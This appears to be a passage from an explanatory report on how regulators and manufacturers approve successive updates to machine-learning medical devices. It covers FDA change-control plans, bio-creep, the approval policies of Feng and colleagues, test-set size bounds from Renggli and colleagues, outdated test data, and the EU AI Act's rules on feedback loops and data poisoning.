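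A plan may also let a device adapt separately to each hospital. This could make the device more accurate at each one, but it creates more versions to test. A device that updated monthly at 100 hospitals would have 1,200 versions a year, and a test on one hospital's patients might be of little use in judging another hospital's version.

### How many devices have a plan

Of the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024, 28 (16.7%) had such a plan, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. Fifteen of the 28 were in radiology.

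A device can have an update plan without learning by itself. Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose the lung disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, is a locked model that its maker has updated under a plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* reports that the new version had to meet the same targets for overall sensitivity and specificity as the original. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom a test correctly clears. The maker also compared the two versions on subgroups of patients, and made sure that no patient's data appeared in more than one of the training, tuning and test sets.

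It is unclear whether the FDA has authorised any device that learns without human review. The FDA wrote in 2024 that it would consider plans for automatic updates, and suggested that makers set limits on what such updates may change. But its example devices are all hypothetical.

### How small losses add up

Suppose a rule allows each update to a model to be up to 0.02 less accurate than the version before it. A model that starts with an accuracy of 0.90 could fall to 0.70 after ten updates, even though every update met the rule. Statisticians call this bio-creep. The term comes from drug trials, where a series of new drugs, each tested only against the one before it, can become gradually less effective.

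There are good reasons to allow a small loss. No finite test can prove that two models are exactly equal, and an update may improve one measure at a slight cost to another. Feng and colleagues therefore count an update as acceptable if it is not much worse on any measure and is better on at least one. Let m_k(f) be the current model's score on measure k, m_k(f′) the update's score, and ε_k the largest loss allowed:

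m_k(f′) ≥ m_k(f) − ε_k for every k

m_k(f′) > m_k(f) for at least one k

Requiring an improvement doesn't prevent bio-creep. Suppose ε is 5 percentage points for both sensitivity and specificity. Each update loses 2.5 points on one measure and gains 1.25 on the other, and the two measures take turns:

| Version | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 80.00% | 80.00% |
| First update | 77.50% | 81.25% |
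| Second update | 78.75% | 78.75% |
| Tenth update | 73.75% | 73.75% |

Each update is acceptable compared with the one before, but the second is already worse than the original on both measures.

A maker might propose such updates with good intentions, for example to make a test cheaper by using fewer measurements. It might also have tuned the model too closely to its training data. Feng and colleagues add a commercial motive, since competitors find it harder to compare their own products with one that keeps changing.

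### Rules for approving a series of updates

Feng and colleagues simulated six approval policies. The two simplest are to approve every update and to approve none. Two others test each update at the 5% significance level, one against the original model and the other against the last approved version.

The remaining two policies compare an update with every version approved so far, starting with the oldest. The update must pass every comparison, so adding comparisons doesn't make a wrong approval more likely. The tests use only data collected after the maker proposed the update, so the maker can't have fitted the model to that data.

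These two policies also limit how errors accumulate over a series of updates. The first, BAC (for "bad approval count"), has an error budget, which in the simulations was an expected 0.2 bad approvals in any window of 15 time points. If the maker proposes one update at each point and divides the budget evenly, each test can have an error rate of only about 1.3%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the same improvement, such a test needs about 50% more data than one at the 5% level. The second policy, BABR, increases the budget whenever a new model proves better than the previous benchmark.

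The table shows sensitivity in three of the simulations, averaged over 50 runs. In the first, the proposed models get gradually worse, as in the example above. In the second, they improve for 15 time points and then alternate between getting worse and improving. In the third, the maker retrains the same kind of model on a growing dataset.

| Policy | Declining proposals, final model | Fluctuating proposals, final model | Growing dataset, average over time |
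|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% |
| Approve everything | Useless | 71.1% | 92.2% |
| Compare with the original | 77.9% | 74.9% | 84.5% |
| Compare with the last version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 84.0% |
| BAC | 77.8% | 79.9% | 82.5% |
| BABR | 77.7% | 79.9% | 82.5% |

Comparing each proposed update only with the last version led to bio-creep when the proposals got worse over time. Comparing only with the original prevented this, but did badly when the proposals fluctuated in quality. The original model was weak in that simulation, so an update could pass even if it was much worse than the current version. BAC and BABR did well in both simulations.

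The third simulation shows that this protection can delay improvements. All the policies that allowed updates ended with a sensitivity of at least 95%, but the stricter ones took longer to reach it. Of 1,000 ill patients spread evenly over the period, BAC would have missed 175 and immediate approval 78. Feng and colleagues conclude that their policies don't substantially reduce the ability to approve good updates. That is fair in comparison with the two simpler tests, but the reduction is large compared with immediate approval when most updates are improvements, which a regulator can't know in advance.

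The FDA's two comparisons, with the original and with the last version, provide some of the same protection. But suppose updates raise a model's sensitivity from 70% to 80%, and the maker allows a 5-point loss in each comparison. Later updates could then lower sensitivity to 65% in small steps. Comparing each update with every earlier version would stop the decline at 75%, apart from errors in the tests. A question in the FDA's appendix refers to "previously validated versions, including the original version", so a maker could choose this stricter rule.

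Even the stricter policies work less well when models' performance varies naturally over time. In another simulation, each proposed update was worse than the current model on average but better at certain moments, and BAC sometimes approved an update at such a moment. Average sensitivity was 68.7%, compared with 71.2% if the maker had never updated the model. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) confirms that the earlier guarantees hold only if the data keep the same distribution, and studies policies for data that change. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts review a device thoroughly every couple of years, with an automatic policy in between.

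### How many test cases a series of updates needs

Feng and colleagues test on new data, but waiting for new patients and their diagnoses takes time, so a manufacturer may prefer to test many updates on one holdout set. Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, worked out how large such a set must be.

Take a single model first. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that accuracy measured on n random cases differs from the true accuracy by ε or more:

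P(|measured accuracy − true accuracy| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

To keep this chance below δ, set the right-hand side equal to δ and solve for n:

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For a tolerance ε of 0.01 and a failure probability δ of 0.001:

n = ln(2,000) / 0.0002 ≈ 38,000

Now suppose the maker tests 32 models, all chosen before anyone sees a result. The Bonferroni correction limits each estimate's chance of failure to δ/32:

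n = ln(2 × 32/0.001) / 0.0002 ≈ 55,000

In practice, developers learn whether one model passed before they build the next. They may then, without meaning to, choose models that suit the accidental features of this particular test set. To allow for this, the calculation has to cover every model they might have built. There is one possible first model, two possible second models (one if the first passed and one if it failed), four possible third models and so on. For 32 rounds, the total is:

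1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2³¹ = 2³² − 1

Replacing 32 with 2³² in the formula gives:

n = [ln(2,000) + 32 ln 2] / 0.0002 ≈ 149,000

Each round doubles the number of possible models but adds only about 3,500 cases to the test set, because the required size depends on the logarithm of that number. Collecting a new set of 55,000 cases for each of the 32 models would take almost 1.8 million. The calculation assumes that developers learn only whether a model passed. An exact score would tell them more about the test set, so the number of possible models would be far larger.

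Renggli and colleagues give slightly lower figures, about 52,000 and 145,000 for the two series, because they limit the error in one direction only.

The FDA raises the same problem in its appendix, where it asks manufacturers who plan to reuse test data how they will avoid learning too much about that data. It doesn't prescribe a sample size.

A tolerance of 0.01 is often impractical in medicine. Sensitivity can be measured only on people who have the disease. If 5% of patients have it, a random sample has to include about 760,000 patients to provide 38,000 with the disease. A wider tolerance needs far fewer cases:

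| Models tested | Cases for a tolerance of 0.01 | Cases for a tolerance of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| One | 38,000 | 1,500 |
| 32, chosen in advance | 55,000 | 2,200 |
| 32, each chosen after earlier results | 149,000 | 6,000 |

A test with a tolerance of 0.05 can't reliably detect a loss of 0.02, but ten such losses over successive updates add up to 0.20. Small test sets therefore make it harder to prevent bio-creep, the gradual decline in performance over a series of approved updates.

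### Ways to reduce the number

Comparing two models takes more cases than measuring one if the calculation ignores how similar the models are. Renggli and colleagues' basic method needs about 642,000 cases for 32 successive comparisons with a tolerance of 0.01 and a failure probability of 0.0001.

However, most updates change only a few predictions. Cases where the old and new models give the same answer don't affect the difference in accuracy, because both models are right or both are wrong. If the models disagree on at most 10% of cases, using Bennett's inequality to account for this lower variation reduces the requirement from 642,000 to about 67,000.

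Experts then need to label only the cases on which the models disagree. Renggli and colleagues calculate that this takes 2,188 labels per update for a single comparison. Allowing for 32 comparisons, each chosen after seeing earlier results, raises the number to about 6,800.

The saving shrinks when a maker also compares the update with the original device, as the FDA recommends. After many updates, the new and original versions may disagree much more often. At 30% disagreement, the test needs about three times as many cases and almost nine times as many labels as at 10%.

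If an independent team receives the results and keeps them from the developers, the maker also needs only the smaller number of cases required for models chosen in advance. The same number is enough if the developers see the results but the maker replaces the test set as soon as a model passes. Until then, every earlier model has failed, so there is only one possible model for each round.

Renggli and colleagues tried their system on eight successive models from a competition to recognise emotions in text. Making the seven comparisons with a tolerance of two percentage points would have required 44,268 cases using Hoeffding's inequality. The improved method needed no more than the 5,509 available.

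### Why an old test set stops being useful

All these calculations assume that the test cases are a random sample of the cases the model will be used on. A set of 149,000 scans from 2024 can give a very precise estimate of how well a model would have done in 2024, but that estimate may be wrong for today's patients.

An outdated test set can also make a gate reject an update that patients need. Suppose hospitals are replacing their scanners:

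| | Current model | Update |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the old scanner | 92% | 90% |
| Accuracy on the new scanner | 80% | 90% |
| Test set, 10% from the new scanner | 90.8% | 90% |
| Today's patients, 70% on the new scanner | 83.6% | 90% |

The test favours the current model, although the update is better for today's patients.

The FDA asks device makers to explain how they will add newer test data or replace older test data so that the results reflect current patients and care. Scores from before and after such a change aren't comparable, so the maker has to keep earlier versions of the model working and run them on the new test set too. Otherwise, it can't tell whether a score changed because of the model or because of the test cases.

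A device maker also has to know when the test set has become outdated. Renggli and colleagues' system can't detect this, and the label-free monitoring methods that hospitals might use have the limits described earlier.

### The EU's rules on feedback loops and poisoning

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, sets requirements for the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems. If a system keeps learning after release, its developer must reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must counteract any such feedback loops. This could cover a loop like that of the sepsis model, which learned from outcomes its own alerts had changed. The developer must also take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning.

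The American approach is more specific about procedure than Article 15. The FDA's guidance is not binding, but an authorised plan is. A device that departs from its plan is generally "adulterated" and "misbranded" under US law, and the maker may not sell it. Article 15 is binding, but it names risks to control without setting an error rate or a test. It can't reasonably require developers to detect every attack, since no test can do that if poisoned data look exactly like natural change.

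The EU has postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, an amendment adopted in May 2026 moved the deadlines, partly because technical standards were late. The rules will now apply to the uses listed in Annex III from 2 December 2027, and to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I from 2 August 2028. The 2024 Act listed the EU's medical device laws in Annex I, so the later date probably applies to most medical AI.

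Developers who follow the official standards can presume that they comply with the corresponding rules. By October 2026, only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared. The others were still in development.
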